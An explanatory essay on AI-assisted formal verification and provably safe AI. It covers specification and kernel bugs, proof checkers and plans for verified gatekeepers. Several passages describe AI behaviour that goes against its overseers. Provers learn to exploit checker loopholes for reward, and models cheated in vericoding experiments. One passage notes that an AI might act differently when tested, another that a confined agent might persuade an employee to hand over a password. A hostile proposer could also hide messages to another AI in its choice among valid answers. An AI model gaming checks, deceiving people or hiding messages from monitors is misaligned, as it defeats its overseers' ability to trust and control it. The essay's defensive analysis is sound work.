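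The closest thing to a fair comparison of verification with and without AI comes from Move, a programming language for blockchain applications. Its borrow checker rejects programs that misuse references to data, for example by deleting a list and then reading its first item. The Lean FRO reports that verifying the borrow checker with AI took 27 working days and produced 39,000 lines, compared with an estimated five to six months without AI. That is a speed-up of roughly four to five times, though the work still needed human insight in places. Nobody did the work without AI, so the speed-up depends on the accuracy of the estimate.

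## What can still be wrong when a proof has been checked?

When a proof assistant accepts a proof, it confirms that a formal statement follows from certain axioms and definitions. But someone may have written the wrong statement, the checker may have a bug, or the computer that runs a verified program may behave differently from the model in the proof.

### A sorting program that returns nothing

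Suppose a specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order. This Dafny program meets it:

```
method Sort(s: seq<int>) returns (r: seq<int>)
  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |r| ==> r[i] <= r[j]
{
  r := [];
}
```

The `ensures` line compares every pair of positions in the output r. An empty list has no pairs, so it satisfies the condition. The proof is valid even though the program discards its input s.

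It isn't enough to add a condition on the output's length or on which values appear in it. The table shows possible outputs for the input [3, 1, 3].

| Output | In order | Same length | Same set of values | Rearrangement of the input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [] | yes | no | no | no |
| [0, 0, 0] | yes | yes | no | no |
| [1, 1, 3] | yes | yes | yes | no |
| [3, 1, 3] | no | yes | yes | yes |
| [1, 3, 3] | yes | yes | yes | yes |

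The missing condition is that the output must be a rearrangement of the input, containing each value exactly as often as the input does. In Dafny this is `ensures multiset(r) == multiset(s)`, since a multiset records how many times each value occurs. This rules out [1, 1, 3], which has one 3 where the input has two. Only one list of integers is both in order and a rearrangement of the input, so the two conditions determine the output. They don't limit the running time, and if the program sorts records by date, they don't determine which of two records with the same date comes first.

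### Errors in real specifications

*We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* (Symbolic Software, 2026) reports a wrong formula in the specification of libcrux, Cryspen's cryptographic library. The key-agreement method ML-KEM compresses numbers below 3329 to d bits and later expands each result x to 3329x / 2^d, rounded to the nearest whole number. To round a division, programmers add half the divisor, here 2^(d−1), before dividing and rounding down. The specification instead adds 1664, which is correct for compression, where the divisor is 3329. For d = 1 and x = 0, it gives ⌊1664/2⌋ = 832 instead of 0.

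The Rust code had the correct formula, so the proof that it matched the specification would have failed if it had been checked. But the project's build settings made the checker accept that part without checking it, and the error remained from August 2024 until February 2026.

Symbolic Software competes with Cryspen and was in a public dispute with it, but anyone can check the arithmetic. For d = 11, the specification differs from the standard on only 640 of the 2,048 possible inputs, not on every input as Symbolic Software claims. Cryspen had said that nobody had yet found a bug in its verified code. The wrong formula doesn't contradict this, because the mistake was in the specification rather than the program.

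A specification can also be correct but useless. *LLMs are bad at vibing specifications* examines one that a developer produced with AI in Alloy, a specification language. The specification defines an import as allowed if the policy accepts unsigned data or the data are signed. It then asserts that an import is not allowed if the policy rejects unsigned data and the data are unsigned. The assertion only restates the definition, so it holds whatever the software does.

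### Definitions, axioms and unfinished steps

A theorem can look right but mean something unexpected because of a definition it relies on. For example, HyperTree Proof Search proved a version of an Olympiad problem that was too easy because Lean defines 2 − 3 as 0 for natural numbers. Rute (2025) describes other causes in *Checking large AI generated projects*: a model may write a faulty definition, the library may contain one, or a file may change the meaning of notation.

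In GasStationManager's discussion *Theorem Proving for Machine Learning* (2026), Eric Vergo describes a neural network in Lean that recognises handwritten digits with about 93% accuracy. He proved three theorems about its training calculations and stated two limits. The theorems rest on seven added axioms, which are statements assumed without proof. They also concern real numbers, while the program uses floating-point numbers, which it rounds after each operation. In floating-point arithmetic, 0.1 + 0.2 does not equal 0.3, so a theorem about real numbers may not hold for the running program.

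Unfinished steps are easier to miss. In April 2025, Wang Jingting noticed that some of the proofs in the paper on DeepSeek-Prover V2, a Lean prover, were false. According to Rute (2025), *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, the cause was a bug in an old version of Lean. When a command that searches for useful facts failed, Lean sometimes filled the gap with `sorry`, a placeholder for a missing proof, and gave no warning.

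Symbolic Software found an unchecked step in libcrux too. One lemma stated that a function returning 12-bit numbers, which run from 0 to 4095, returns only 0 or 1. The author had apparently copied the lemma from a similar function without updating the bound. The build skipped slow proofs by default, and no automated run turned them on. The project's status page still listed the file as fully verified.

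### Bugs in the kernel

The Collatz conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly apply one rule: halve the number if it is even, and triple it and add 1 if it is odd. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" that he had produced with AI assistance. Lean's official kernel accepted it, and so did a week-old version of the independent checker nanoda.

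skybrian-links' *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* quotes an explanation by Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator. The official kernel failed to check one part of certain definitions. The older nanoda did check that part, but it had an unrelated bug, and Kumar's proof exploited both. Kiran Gopinathan then reduced the disproof to a short proof of "false", from which any statement follows. Lean's developers posted a fix an hour after his report. The nanoda bug had been public and fixed for a week, and Kumar could not rule out that the model had seen the report.

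Lean FRO's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) reports another kernel bug from the same summer as Kumar's, which Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. The August release notes, Lean FRO's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026), list five fixes for faults that could let the kernel accept a false theorem, and one for a possible sixth such fault. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* points out that other proof assistants, including Isabelle, have had such bugs too.

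An ordinary proof is very unlikely to trigger the Collatz bug. Lean normally rejects the faulty definition before it reaches the kernel, so an attacker has to bypass Lean's usual front end.

Independent kernels helped here, since the false proof needed two separate bugs and an up-to-date nanoda would have rejected it. This protection depends on how independent the checkers are. Lean FRO's page *Checker "lean4lean"* describes lean4lean as a derivative of the official kernel that probably shares some of its bugs, and it did share the one involved here. So lean4lean's acceptance of the Riemann Hypothesis proof is weaker evidence than nanoda's.

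### Compiler, hardware and surroundings

Even if the kernel is right, other software has to run the verified program. Ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a file-compression program in Lean, and proved that decompressing a compressed file of less than a gigabyte gives back the original. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break it. The tester removed the theorems and documentation to hide the fact that the code was verified, then had Claude attack the program with automatically generated inputs.

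After more than 105 million runs, Claude had found no memory errors in lean-zip's own Lean code, but it did find one in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that supports every compiled Lean program. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved 24 + n bytes. Its 64-bit arithmetic wraps around after 2^64 − 1, so for the largest possible n it reserved only 23 bytes and could then write past the end of that space. Claude also found that a small malformed archive could crash lean-zip by making it request an enormous amount of memory. That fault was in the code that reads archives, and no theorems had been proved about that code.

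Compiled code can also affect the proof itself. Harmonic's Olympiad proofs from July 2025 used a Lean tactic that accepts the result of running a compiled program as correct. People have repeatedly used compiler bugs to prove false statements with this tactic. Kim Morrison reviewed each use in Harmonic's proofs by hand and concluded that they were sound.

Proofs about software also usually assume that the processor follows its manual. Meltdown, a flaw disclosed in January 2018, let ordinary programs on many Intel chips read memory reserved for the operating system. A proof of memory isolation based on the manual would have remained valid during such an attack.

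Assumptions about people and outside services can also fail. In April 2026, an attacker took $292 million from KelpDAO, a cryptocurrency service. Runtime Verification (2026) reports that the contract holding the money did what its designers intended. It released the funds when it received a signed message, but the attacker had compromised the one outside verifier whose signature it required. The contract had been audited but not formally verified, and a proof that it released funds only on a valid signature would not have prevented the theft.

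### Provers that learn to pass the checker

A person who makes a mistake in a proof seldom happens to hit a rare bug in the checker. A model in training is more likely to hit one because it tries huge numbers of proofs and repeats whatever earns a reward. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a hard theorem, and the only one that passes exploits a loophole. The average reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33. Under group relative policy optimisation, the method described earlier, the exploit gets an advantage of +2.65 and each of the other seven attempts gets −0.38. Training then makes the exploit more likely, and it may work on other theorems too. The risk is greatest for problems that the model cannot solve honestly, because only the exploit earns a reward on them.

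Models have already taken advantage of such loopholes. The HyperTree Proof Search model used the rounded arithmetic in an early version of Equations to prove that 2 = 3, and Tan's models exploited weak Dafny specifications. Bursuc and colleagues found that models cheated in various ways during their vericoding experiments, so they screened every solution for these cheats before accepting it. After the DeepSeek-Prover incident, Lean users discussed how to make the checks in reinforcement learning more robust.

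At the end of 2025, Rute thought deliberate exploits had been rare. The Collatz case came seven months later. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the fix, suggested that both bugs were discovered at nearly the same time because strong models can now find them. If so, developers can use the same models to find bugs first, as Hulin did.

### Fixing the statement before the proof arrives

A prover that controls both the theorem and its proof can make the theorem easier to prove. SafeVerify, a tool by the pseudonymous developer GasStationManager, therefore compares two files. A trusted person writes the first, which contains the theorem, any new definitions it needs, and `sorry` in place of the proof. The prover submits the second, which contains the full proof. SafeVerify rechecks the proof with Lean's kernel, confirms that the theorem matches the one in the first file, and checks that the proof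 uses only the standard axioms.

In September 2025, SafeVerify handled only single files and trusted their imports. For large projects, Rute suggested extracting a template containing only the main theorem and its definitions. A person would inspect the template, a second tool would re-check every file in the project, and SafeVerify would compare the finished files with the template. In May 2025, Rute had called for an official checker safe to use on AI-written proofs. Comparator, which the Lean FRO released later that year, does much the same job as SafeVerify.

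Each defence covers a different fault:

| Fault | What can expose it |
|---|---|
| The submission changes the theorem or a definition | SafeVerify or Comparator |
| The proof contains `sorry` or an extra axiom | A list of the axioms used |
| The submitted code skips or tampers with the kernel's check | Running the kernel again in a separate process |
| The kernel has a bug | An up-to-date independent kernel |
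| The agreed statement is wrong | Human review and tests of the statement |

A list of the axioms each proof used would have exposed the false DeepSeek proofs, but it would not expose a kernel bug, because a proof can exploit one without using any extra axiom. Comparator does not always help either, since two of the five faults in the August release notes affected people who relied on it without an external checker.

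None of these tools can check whether the trusted person wrote the right theorem. Adams argues in *Proof Auditing Formalised Mathematics* that someone independent should audit formal proofs, because formalisation is open to error and mathematicians have no accepted process for checking it. For a famous conjecture, many experts can examine the formal statement in advance, as happened with the Riemann Hypothesis. Timothy Chow, in Rute's discussion of unsolved problems, thinks it is much harder for a referee to confirm that a formal lemma matches the one in an ordinary paper.

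### Testing a specification

One way to test a specification is to try it on examples. The corrected sorting specification should accept the output [1, 3, 3] for the input [3, 1, 3] and reject [1, 1, 3]. Mathematicians can test definitions in a similar way. The Liquid Tensor Experiment, a large formalisation project in Lean, proved theorems that characterise each important definition, so that readers could see it had the expected properties.

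Mutation testing makes small changes to a correct program. For example, a sorting program might be changed to drop the last item or reverse a comparison. The tester then tries to prove that each altered program meets the specification. If a proof succeeds for a program that gives wrong answers, the specification is too weak. The original sorting specification would fail this test, since [1, 3] is in order even though an item is missing. Some changes don't affect the output, though. For example, a program that swaps two neighbouring integers when the first is larger can also swap them when they are equal.

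Bugs that developers have already fixed make more realistic tests than invented bugs do. DeepMind put two such bugs back into libsignal to test its specifications. *AI coding benchmarks need proofs not just tests* examines bugs that developers had merged and later fixed, taken from SWE-Bench, a benchmark built from real software projects. In these case studies, a formal specification could distinguish the faulty code from the repaired version, but the project's own tests could not.

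When a formal version of the statement already exists, a prover can check whether a new translation is equivalent to it. According to VentureBeat's *Theorem wants to stop AI-written bugs before they ship*, the company Theorem says that its AI system translated 1,276 problems from Rocq into Lean and proved each translation equivalent to the original. This check catches translation errors but not errors in the Rocq version. It also doesn't work when the only source is ordinary language, because a kernel cannot compare a formal statement with an English sentence.

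### How often are generated statements wrong?

In the same discussion of unsolved problems, Boris Alexeev calls mistranslated statements the biggest problem when nobody is trying to cheat. The available measurements support his concern. In results published in 2025, AlphaProof's translator correctly translated 60% of 50 Olympiad problems on its first try. On VeriContest, released in May 2026, GPT-5.5 wrote a correct specification for 48.31% of programming problems in one attempt. The true share may be lower, because the benchmark checked most of those specifications only by running tests.

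Bursuc and colleagues kept 10,868 of their 12,504 specifications after checking that they compiled, had the right format and were of adequate quality. These checks excluded 13% of the specifications, including some that were correct, and let some wrong ones through. In their manual check of solved tasks, about 24% of the specifications were too weak or poorly translated. Many of those translations were from one formal language to another, which should be easier than translating from ordinary language.

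CLEVER, a Lean benchmark from 2025, uses a stricter test. A model must write a specification that matches a hidden correct one and then write a program that provably meets it. *May-June 2025 Progress in Guaranteed Safe AI* quotes the benchmark's developers, who concluded that all the methods they tried struggled to do both.

These models are older than the ones used for the largest proofs of late 2026, so current error rates may be lower. But even a low error rate matters in a large project. The repositories in the Vero benchmark average 63 specifications each. If a model had an independent 99% chance of writing each specification correctly, it would get all 63 right only about 53% of the time.

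### False security

Gerwin Klein, who led the paper on seL4's proof, now runs the verification company Proofcraft with June Andronick. According to Inc. Russia, they warn that developers may feel safer than they are when AI also writes the specifications. Developers who know their code is unverified have a reason to keep testing it, and a proof against a weak specification may remove that reason without improving the code.

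Will Wilson, head of the software-testing company Antithesis, says that a proof cannot protect against hardware failures or mistakes by users. His company spent millions of dollars on formal verification, and its own tests then found more defects in the code. Inc. Russia doesn't report whether the proofs covered the parts with the defects. This matters because both bugs in lean-zip were outside the proofs. Wilson also has a commercial interest, since his company sells a service that tests software by simulating failures (Lazarus, 2026, *Startup Antithesis turns years of real-world chaos into hours of simulated mayhem*).

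Advocates of verification mostly accept these limits. Ilya Sergey, chief scientist of the verification start-up &Truth, compares proofs to the calculations engineers make before building a bridge. Those calculations also depend on assumptions about loads and materials. Vitalik Buterin, the creator of Ethereum, agrees that verification won't solve every problem but considers it an important defence against cyberattacks. *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* argues that a proof rules out mismatches between code and its specification, but that attackers can still exploit mismatches between the specification and the world, as well as side channels, which leak secrets through things like timing. The essay recommends verification as one of several layers of defence.

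Runtime Verification's *AI is making software harder to secure* adds that writing a specification is useful in itself, because whoever writes it has to name everyone the system trusts. A specification for KelpDAO would have recorded its reliance on a single verifier, though someone would still have had to recognise that as a danger. Metz notes in *Cyber Defence* that designers cannot anticipate everything that will go wrong once people start using a program.

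Specifications are easier to get right when they require less of the program. Anthropic and Theorem had Claude turn existing tests for 123 open-source libraries into formal specifications, then prove that 239 entry points to the libraries would not crash under stated conditions. RBC-Ukraine's *Приховані помилки у ПЗ* reports that the work exposed hundreds of bugs, some of which had gone undetected through years of testing. One, in an image decoder, appeared only with an input of almost 64 megabytes. The proofs cover single-threaded programs in a simulated Linux environment, and only the properties in the specifications, so an image decoder that never crashes can still produce the wrong picture.

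## Could proofs make AI systems themselves safe?

People use the phrase "provably safe AI" for several kinds of proof, some much more developed than others. A proof can be about an AI's neural network, the code or plans the AI produces, the software that runs and confines the AI, or the AI's effects on the world.

| Subject of the proof | Example of a theorem | Progress by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
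| Neural network | Small changes to a picture never change its label | Thousands of proofs, for networks far smaller than leading language models |
| Code or plans from an AI | A sorting program returns a sorted rearrangement of its input | Proofs about deployed code such as libsignal; much less for plans |
| Software around an AI | An agent cannot read another program's memory | Verified components such as seL4 |
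| Effects on the world | A controller never lets a reservoir overflow | Proofs about simplified models of small control systems |

### Proofs about neural networks

A trained network is a fixed mathematical function, so a verifier can try to prove facts about every input in a given range. Researchers most often study local robustness. For a picture x with pixel values x₁, …, xₙ, it requires that

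f(x′) = f(x) whenever |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every i,

where f(x) is the network's label for the picture and ε is the largest permitted change to any pixel.

Most leading verifiers work by computing bounds. Take a tiny network with two inputs, each between 0 and 1:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), y = h₁ + h₂.

ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. Suppose the verifier has to prove that y ≤ 1.5. Both differences lie between −1 and 1, so h₁ and h₂ each lie between 0 and 1, and adding their upper bounds gives only y ≤ 2. That bound is too loose because h₁ and h₂ cannot both be positive. The verifier therefore splits the problem into two cases. If x₁ ≥ x₂, then h₂ = 0 and y ≤ 1. If x₁ < x₂, then h₁ = 0 and again y ≤ 1.

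With n such units, there are up to 2^n cases. ACAS Xu, a set of small networks that advise aircraft on how to avoid collisions, has 300 units per network, which would give about 2 × 10^90 cases. Tighter bounds let a verifier skip nearly all of them, but checking the rest can still exceed its time limit.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 verifiers. For each of the main track's 3,373 problems, a verifier had to prove a property of a neural network or find an input that breaks it. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of them (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. A deliberately simple baseline settled 46%, so many of the problems were fairly easy. The teams help choose the problems, and α,β-CROWN's developers proposed seven of the 24 benchmarks.

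The largest network in the competition was VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. GPT-3, released in 2020, had more than a thousand times as many. One benchmark tests transformers, the architecture behind language models, but its two networks have at most 76,000 parameters and correctly label only about 60% of ordinary test pictures. Some research aims at larger models. Ladner and colleagues cite *ZonoGPT*, a September 2026 paper on methods intended for large GPT models.

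Training a network for robustness also lowers its accuracy. One image classifier in the competition, trained to be easy to verify, labelled 83.5% of test pictures correctly. For 66.0% of the pictures, α,β-CROWN could also prove that the label stays correct when every pixel changes by up to 2/255 of the full brightness range. For a similar network trained to withstand changes of 8/255, which a person would still barely notice, the corresponding figures were 57.2% and 35.5%.

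Anyone relying on these results has to trust the verifiers. α,β-CROWN gave one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94 such answers. Vibecheck came second, and its developers wrote it in two months with the coding agent Claude Code. The organisers hope eventually to require every verifier to supply a proof that a separate program can check.

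It is also hard to say what to prove about a language model. The competition's closest example uses small classifiers that recognise, for instance, when a user is asking a chatbot whether it is human. A separate language model turns each sentence into 30 numbers. The verifier then proves that the classifier gives the right answer for every point in a box around a sentence and some of its paraphrases. The proof doesn't cover the language model, and a new paraphrase may fall outside the box. Nobody has a formula for "never helps someone build a weapon" that a verifier could apply to a model's text, so faster verification would not be enough to prove it.

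### Confining an AI with verified software

A proof about the software around an AI can ignore the neural network. The operating system treats the AI as an untrusted program and restricts the memory, files and connections it can use, whatever it tries to do. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the 2026 plan for a British research programme, cites HACMS, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, as an encouraging precedent. In HACMS, seL4 and other verified components withstood sustained attacks by professional testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter.

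Those testers were people, and an AI agent may find routes they missed. But if the proof and its assumptions hold, even a more intelligent attacker cannot break the proved property and has to find something the proof left out. Developers attributed several AI incidents in 2026 to misconfigured test environments. A proof about code covers such errors only if the specification includes the configuration.

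A proof of confinement also doesn't cover what passes through the permitted channels. If an agent is allowed to send e-mail, the proof remains valid even when the agent's messages persuade an employee to give it a password. Closing every channel would prevent this but make the agent useless.

### Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes extending such controls from computers to the physical world. It starts with proof-carrying code, an idea from the 1990s in which a program comes with a proof that it meets a specification. Provably compliant hardware would run only programs with such proofs. Secure chips would also enforce "provable contracts", which allow a device to act only after it has checked that the action meets a formal rule. Further contracts would govern who may change those rules.

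The paper applies this to a terrorist group that uses AI to design and spread a virus. The design program would not produce a design without a proof that the design is safe for people. If the group found another program, the graphics chips would not run it without a certificate. The DNA synthesis machine and the drones meant to disperse the virus would each require their own proof. The group would have to defeat all of these controls.

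Tegmark and Omohundro expect the deployed code to be an ordinary program rather than a neural network. They argue that networks are valuable mainly because they learn well, and that once a network has found a good algorithm, an ordinary program could run it just as efficiently. An AI would extract the algorithm from the network, rewrite it as a program and prove the program correct. The talk *Provably Safe AI* describes a small example in which researchers trained a network to add numbers, automatically extracted its algorithm as Python code, and used Dafny to prove that the algorithm adds any numbers correctly.

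Addition is a favourable case because it has a short exact algorithm. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) illustrates the difficulty with a physicist who can write down how to steer a rocket but not how she recognises her mother. If much of a language model's skill is like recognising a person, the extracted program will be either much less capable than the model or as hard to understand as the network it replaced.

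The paper's title calls this "the only path to controllable AGI" (artificial general intelligence). Tegmark and Omohundro base their argument on Gödel's completeness theorem, by which a statement true in every model of a theory has a proof from that theory. A computer has finitely many states, so if no proof of a safety property exists, some sequence of events must violate it. They conclude that a sufficiently powerful and malicious AI will find and exploit that sequence.

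The first step is sound for a fully specified finite machine, but the conclusion does not follow, because a system can lack an absolute proof and still be safe in practice. For example, no one can prove that an attacker will never guess a 256-bit key, since one of the 2^256 possible guesses is right. Yet an attacker making a trillion guesses a second would need about 10^57 years on average to find it.

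### One decision through a world model, a specification and a verifier

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) describe a broader family of approaches, in which the AI itself may remain a neural network. They consider testing inadequate for advanced AI, partly because an AI might recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. They therefore ask for a quantitative guarantee built from three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier shows that the AI meets the specification according to the world model.

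As an invented example, suppose an AI controls the gate of a reservoir whose water stands at 9.2 metres. The world model is

next level = level + inflow − release,

with one step per hour. Inflow raises the water by between 0.1 and 0.5 metres an hour, and the model assigns no probabilities within that range. The specification says that the level must stay below 10 metres for the next three hours, and that the release must not exceed 0.35 metres an hour, because more would flood a town downstream.

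The AI proposes to release 0.2 metres an hour. The verifier calculates that the worst permitted inflow would bring the level to 9.2 + 3 × (0.5 − 0.2) = 10.1 metres. It rejects the plan and returns this case as a counterexample. The AI then proposes 0.3 metres an hour. The worst level is now 9.2 + 3 × (0.5 − 0.3) = 9.8 metres, so the verifier accepts the plan and the gate opens.

The guarantee can also be a probability. If the chance of an inflow above 0.5 metres is at most 1 in 10,000 in any one hour, the chance of at least one such inflow in three hours is at most 3 in 10,000, so the plan has at most that chance of breaking the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues also allow a weaker guarantee, a risk estimate that becomes more accurate as the verifier does more computing.

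Even in this small case, the plan that the verifier approved can leave the operators with no safe choice. If the water is at 9.8 metres and the heavy inflow continues, it rises by 0.15 metres an hour even at the largest permitted release, and passes 10 metres within two hours. A better specification would require that a safe choice always remain available, which is harder to prove.

The proof also depends on what the world model contains. This model has no term for a jammed gate or a landslide, so the proof does not account for either. Dalrymple and colleagues require the model to cover every future effect that matters to the specification, and to overestimate the dangers where it can't be exact. That is feasible for a gate with one function, but for a chatbot the relevant effects include what millions of readers do with its answers.

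Proofs of this form already exist for small control systems. One benchmark in the neural-network competition has nine control tasks, each described by two to six numbers, in which verifiers try to prove that the system never leaves its safe region. Another concerns the stability of a drone that moves in two dimensions. To make verification easier, its developers replaced the drone's equations of motion with a small neural network trained to approximate them. Any proof therefore applies to the approximation, and someone still has to bound the approximation error before the result can be applied to the drone.

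### ARIA's change of plan

In 2024, Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) began a £59 million programme, led by Dalrymple, to put these ideas into practice. Ammann describes its original aim as showing that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees. This was meant to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper". The programme had three parts: mathematical tools, AI models trained to use them, and applications. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) announced that nine teams would work on applications in safety-critical areas.

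In late 2025, ARIA cancelled the part that would have trained specialised models, shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general models had improved faster than he expected and would probably acquire the necessary skills anyway. He thought it more likely than not that he would have chosen none of the applicants. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for this work to the mathematical tools.

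ARIA then dropped a planned second round on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity, though the existing projects continue to their scheduled end. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the original plan assumed that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available, and this turned out to be wrong. Ammann, who has replaced Dalrymple as director, adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient to AI by proving important software and hardware correct.

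ARIA has given £22 million to eight cybersecurity projects, including one on containing AI agents and another on the code on millions of Android devices. ARIA (2026) argued in its call for proposals that reducing the opportunities for cyberattack would let defenders focus their limited resources elsewhere. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids and water systems.

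The programme runs until the end of 2027 and has more plans than results. One of the earlier teams interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, and built mathematical models of those chains. ARIA's account of the programme in December 2026 included no measured gain in safety and no finished system with a proved limit on harm. ARIA stopped before a full trial of gatekeepers, so its change of plan is not evidence that they fail. The change does suggest that the ability to write proofs is spreading faster than the political agreement that gatekeepers would need.

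### An untrusted proposer and a trusted checker

A narrower idea has survived these changes, which is to have a small, trusted program accept or reject whatever the AI proposes. Tegmark and Omohundro would let an AI write both the code and its proof, but not the proof checker. They note that a checker for Metamath takes about 300 lines of Python. A proof assistant's kernel already does this job for machine-written proofs, and barring bugs and specification errors, it works just as well if the AI is hostile.

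The method can also apply to things other than programs when a short certificate is enough. One kind of certificate, a Lyapunov function, assigns a number to each state of a physical system. If the checker confirms that the number falls at every step until the system reaches its target, the system can never move to a state with a higher number. An AI searches for the function because finding one can be very hard, while checking it is much easier. Ammann wants to store such certificates next to the models they refer to, along with counterexamples from failed attempts.

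This arrangement fails when nobody can write down what the checker should accept. A company asking an AI for a business strategy, or a government asking for advice in a crisis, has no formula that separates good answers from harmful ones. A person has to judge the answer, and the AI may be able to mislead that person.

A hostile proposer can also hide information in its choice among answers that meet the specification. If a planner can choose among 1,024 delivery schedules that all pass the check, its choice can carry 10 bits, since 2^10 = 1,024. A hundred such choices can carry 1,000 bits, enough for a short secret key or a message to another AI. Developers can reduce the leak by making the checker accept only one answer, such as the cheapest schedule with ties broken alphabetically, but proving that no cheaper schedule exists may be much harder.

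The checker must also control every route by which the AI can act, and something safe must happen when it rejects a proposal. For systems that can't just stop, such as an aircraft in mid-air, Ammann describes a main controller with a monitor and a backup controller, and the proof covers their combined behaviour. She accepts that the programme's approach still depends partly on how reliable and well aligned the AI agents are. An agent that writes only proofs doesn't need to be trusted, but one that also helps people write specifications and models could steer them towards convenient omissions.

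### Which objections do cheap proofs answer?

Formal verification is still rare after decades of research, and sceptics take this as a sign that it will not scale to something as complex as AI safety. Tegmark and Omohundro reply that it has been rare because it took too much human labour, and that AI will remove this obstacle. For software, the evidence so far mostly supports them, as with DeepMind's work on libsignal.

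A related worry is that an AI able to do all this proving might itself be dangerous, in which case the proofs would come too late. Tegmark and Omohundro similarly concede that an AI may need general intelligence to translate its own knowledge into code. They would instead have a second AI study the first one's network. The worry is now weaker for software proofs, since current models can already help harden computer systems. It remains serious for the larger plan, because no AI has yet produced a trustworthy model of society or human biology.

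Making proofs easier to produce helps much less with the physical world. Physics, chemistry and biology do not supply a complete set of symbolic rules from which a prover could derive how an AI's action will affect people. The speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated* says that proofs about biology would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology, as well as quantum chemistry. Tegmark and Omohundro answer that any physical system can be approximated as a computation, and they list bounding the errors of these approximations as an open problem. Engineers can often find useful bounds for an aircraft, but nobody knows how to find them for a new virus in a human population.

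A DNA synthesis machine could still run a more modest check by refusing any order without a valid signature from a licensed laboratory. A proof could show that its software enforces this rule. Tegmark and Omohundro include signature checks among the things a provable contract can do. Such a proof is feasible, but it shows only that someone authorised the order, and the people who sign must still judge whether the DNA is harmless.

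Even with perfect laws, prediction would require accurate data about the present. Suppose that the error in a measurement doubles every hour. An initial error of one part in a million becomes as large as the measured quantity after 20 hours, since 2^20 is about a million. A verifier can allow for such errors by considering every state consistent with the measurements, but after a few hours there may be so many possible states that it rejects every plan. Tegmark and Omohundro propose sensors with proved accuracy. Better sensors help, but in this example each doubling of accuracy only delays the same error by one hour.

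Physical devices also need inspection. Anyone can recheck a proof about a program, but a proof about a lock or a chip applies to a particular object only if that object matches its design and nobody has altered it. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest sensors that detect tampering and erase a device's secret keys. They admit that an attacker could trigger this response to disable the device. Proofs that are easy to produce could improve the design of such devices, but someone would still have to control manufacturing.

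The last difficulty is getting people to accept the restrictions. If only some chips require proofs, a malicious user will buy the others, so Tegmark and Omohundro call for a global standard in which proofs would play the role that drug trials play in medicine. *Formal Verification is Overrated* supports using AI to write verified software but argues that verified tools could not compete with generally capable AI, and so could not replace it. Making proofs easier to produce would narrow that gap for tasks with a clear specification, but it would not give a company a reason to withhold a profitable general model whose effects nobody can specify.

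## Does progress in machine proving help safety more than it adds risk?

Better provers can harden software and may help to confine AI systems, but the same research could bring more dangerous AI systems sooner. Whether to speed up this research depends on which effect is larger, and the answer may differ between building provers and writing specifications.

### Differential progress

*Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) argues that a feasible technology with large commercial potential is probably impossible to stop, but that people can influence how fast technologies arrive and in what order. It calls for differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the dangers of other technologies. In biology, for example, vaccines and sensors should come before new weapons. If a development helps attack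 and defence equally, Bostrom considers it neutral for security unless a responsible country makes it first.

Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon later widened the idea to differential intellectual progress, according to a guide by Convergence Analysis, a research group that studies existential risk. They wanted work on the scientific, philosophical and technical problems of AI safety to outpace work on AI capabilities. Their version covers both ideas and technologies, so it applies to a theorem about how AI agents behave as well as to a tool that verifies code. Convergence Analysis proposes "differential progress" as a still broader term for prioritizing risk-reducing developments of any kind. Because the term concerns only risk, a prover that slightly increased risk would not qualify, but it could still be worth building for its mathematics.

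It is often hard to say which technologies count as differential technological development. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, gives the example of a shield against long-range missiles, which looks purely defensive but may make a country more willing to strike first because it no longer fears retaliation. He also points out that Bostrom's paper recommended developing superintelligence early because it could reduce other risks, a view he suspects few people would now share. Nielsen advises people to reassess regularly whether a line of work qualifies.

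### Three tests and an invented example

For a particular project, the idea comes down to three tests:

1. How much sooner will the project make safety uses available?
2. How much sooner will it make dangerous capabilities available?
3. How much of each effect would have happened anyway?

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that AI systems able to break into most computers will exist in 36 months, and that verified software able to keep them out will be ready in 40, leaving four months of exposure. A proposed project would build a stronger prover and use it to finish the verified software three months sooner, but its methods would also speed up general AI research.

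| Case | Dangerous systems exist | Verified software is ready | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| No project | Month 36.0 | Month 40 | 4.0 months |
| Project makes AI research 2% faster | Month 35.3 | Month 37 | 1.7 months |
| Project makes AI research 10% faster | Month 32.7 | Month 37 | 4.3 months |

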